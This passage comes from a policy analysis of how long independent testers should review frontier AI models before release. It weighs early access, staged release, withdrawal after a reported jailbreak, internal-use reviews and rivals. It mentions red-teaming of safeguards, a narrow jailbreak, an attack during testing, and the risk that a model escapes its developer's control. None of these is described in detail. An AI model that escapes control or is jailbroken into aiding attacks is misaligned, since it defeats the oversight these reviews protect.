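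The figure of one half is a guess. If later training created the flaw, testing an early snapshot wouldn't find it. METR's published findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 came from a snapshot taken well before release, which shows that testers can get early access but not how much of what they learn still holds at launch.

A developer could also hand over a version without the tools or training that will make the final one dangerous. Testers would need a few days with the final model to check for this, and the right to restart the review if the two versions differed too much.

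Early access also gives more people outside the company longer access to an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards removed. Anthropic wants anyone with that kind of access to maintain security in proportion to the damage a theft could do. A small evaluator might struggle to afford that security, so early access may suit government testers better.

### Releasing in stages, or withdrawing later

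In a staged release, a small group of trusted partners gets the model first, and testers keep working until everyone else gets it. Suppose that, in the original example, testers have ten working days before the partners get the model and 22 more before the public does. They then have a 39% chance of finding a flaw before the partners get access and an 80% chance of finding it before the public does. The partners wait only two weeks, and the public release still follows a 45-day review.

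A staged release works only if testers keep their access during the first stage and somebody has to approve the move to the second. The executive order guarantees neither. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). With a standing rule instead of a request, developers would know what had to happen before the public launch. The rule would also have to cap the number of partners. Otherwise, a company could call all its largest customers "trusted" and sell them the model before the tests were finished.

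A short review with a power to withdraw goes further by releasing the model to the public while testing continues. After ten working days without a discovery, the chance of a flaw in the example is still 6.3%. If testers keep working at the same pace after the launch, a flaw they missed stays in public use for another 20 working days on average. That might be tolerable if the flaw causes harm slowly, but it would be disastrous if the flaw helps someone make a biological weapon. Withdrawal also hardly helps if the developer has published the weights.

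The Fable 5 case shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, and how much disruption that causes. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone. Customers got the model back on 1 July, 19 days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

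In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. Anthropic believed the order was a response to a much narrower jailbreak. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, already known weaknesses, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.

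Anthropic was defending its product, and the government hadn't published its evidence. But if the company's account is right, the testers and the officials who ordered the withdrawal were using different standards. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall. A law that relied on withdrawal would need to specify what findings justify one, ideally by the same standard testers applied before release.

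Officials could also err in the other direction. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and an official might hesitate to take a product away from that many people over a risk that hasn't yet caused harm.

### What developers and their critics propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to require independent evaluations, but neither has proposed a number of days. OpenAI's blueprint leaves the time limit for Congress to set. The blueprint would make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and would require the developer to publish the findings and its response.

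OpenAI's main reason for a firm time limit is "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing improved versions often and learning from how people use them. It also doesn't want a single institution to act as gatekeeper. Khan accepts this aim as legitimate but thinks that leaving CAISI without the power to block a release removes the system's only hard stop. She estimates that a draft House bill would have given CAISI about $100 million a year, and expects skilled people to be harder to get than computing power. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), repeated the company's call for compulsory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection".

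Anthropic's June framework has no review deadline. Developers would regularly hire an independent evaluator, and a government agency could act if the evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" to do the job well. Penalties could include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

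Under this approach, a developer couldn't gain anything by stalling. But the agency would have to work out afterwards how much time had been enough, and an evaluator hoping to be hired again might not complain. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators to developers at random in high-stakes cases, which would help.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares powerful models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but only for four kinds of risk and with protections against political favouritism. He also worries that lawmakers are at least a year behind the technology.

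Safety groups also objected to what Anthropic's leaked October bill would require a judge to consider in a case about blocking a model. Hashim reports that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The court would still hear about that danger, since the government has to prove it, but the instruction covers only the delay side of the trade-off between delay and risk.

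The critics also objected that evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. A developer could then choose an evaluator that promised to finish in a week, so the review might be short even without a deadline.

Some opponents of compulsory review accept testing but want it to stay voluntary. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the Trump administration had no authority to make developers submit their models, but could set up voluntary testing through CAISI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The legal objection applies only to the president acting alone, so Congress could remove it by passing a law that requires review. A voluntary system is also quicker to set up and change, which matters while test methods are still developing. But it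 can't make developers wait for a review to finish, and developers with problems to hide have less reason to take part.

### Models that stay inside the company

A review tied to public release misses whatever a developer does with a model beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test. Staff may also use a model for months to write code or run experiments, and a company that decides not to sell the model can keep using it.

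Both companies accept this objection. OpenAI's blueprint says that evaluations triggered by release may not show governments enough, and proposes regular assessments by certified outsiders. These would cover how companies use and monitor their most capable models internally, and how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they offer to customers and any "substantially riskier" model they use internally.

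If reports are six months apart and staff start using a model at a random point between two of them, the next report comes three months later on average. The model might be obsolete by then. Anthropic acknowledges that reports may need to be more frequent if AI progress speeds up.

Starting the review when a model is first widely used inside the company would close more of the gap, but that moment would be hard to define. The same few testers would also have to examine more models, including some that never reach the public.

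A release review is still useful after a model has been used internally, because release brings different dangers. Inside a company, the main worries are that the model escapes its developer's control or that someone steals it. Release gives millions of people access, and some will try to misuse the model, so tests of its safeguards matter most then. A sensible system would review internal risks on a regular schedule and require a separate review before release.

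### Rivals that don't wait

The other common objection is that any delay helps competitors who face no review. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument when the company replaced its self-imposed limits with a nonbinding framework. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats* quotes him as saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But a law that applied to every American developer would remove the problem of acting alone, at least within the United States.

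Foreign rivals would still gain something, though probably less than it sounds. A developer can train its next model while testers examine the current one, so a 30-day review delays each model by a month, but the delays don't accumulate. A six-month lead over foreign rivals would shrink to five months and stay there. The loss would be larger if models had to queue for testers, or if the company needed customer feedback to build the next version. If the company's lead was less than a month, a rival could overtake it during the review.

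The objection is strongest for open-weight models. Once a foreign developer has published one, anyone can download it, and no American deadline applies. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using models that haven't been through a recognised safety evaluation, and tighter export controls on advanced chips. That ban on federal use would protect the government's own computers and put some commercial pressure on developers, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the model. The White House framework reportedly exempts open models, even though they are the hardest to withdraw.

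A reviewer could measure how much danger a model adds to what is already freely available. If a published model can do the same harm, holding back a new one for 90 days achieves little, so the reviewer could shorten the wait. Anthropic used this reasoning about Fable 5 when it said that rival models could find the same weaknesses. But if officials accepted this argument too readily, the least careful developer in the world would set the standard for everyone else.
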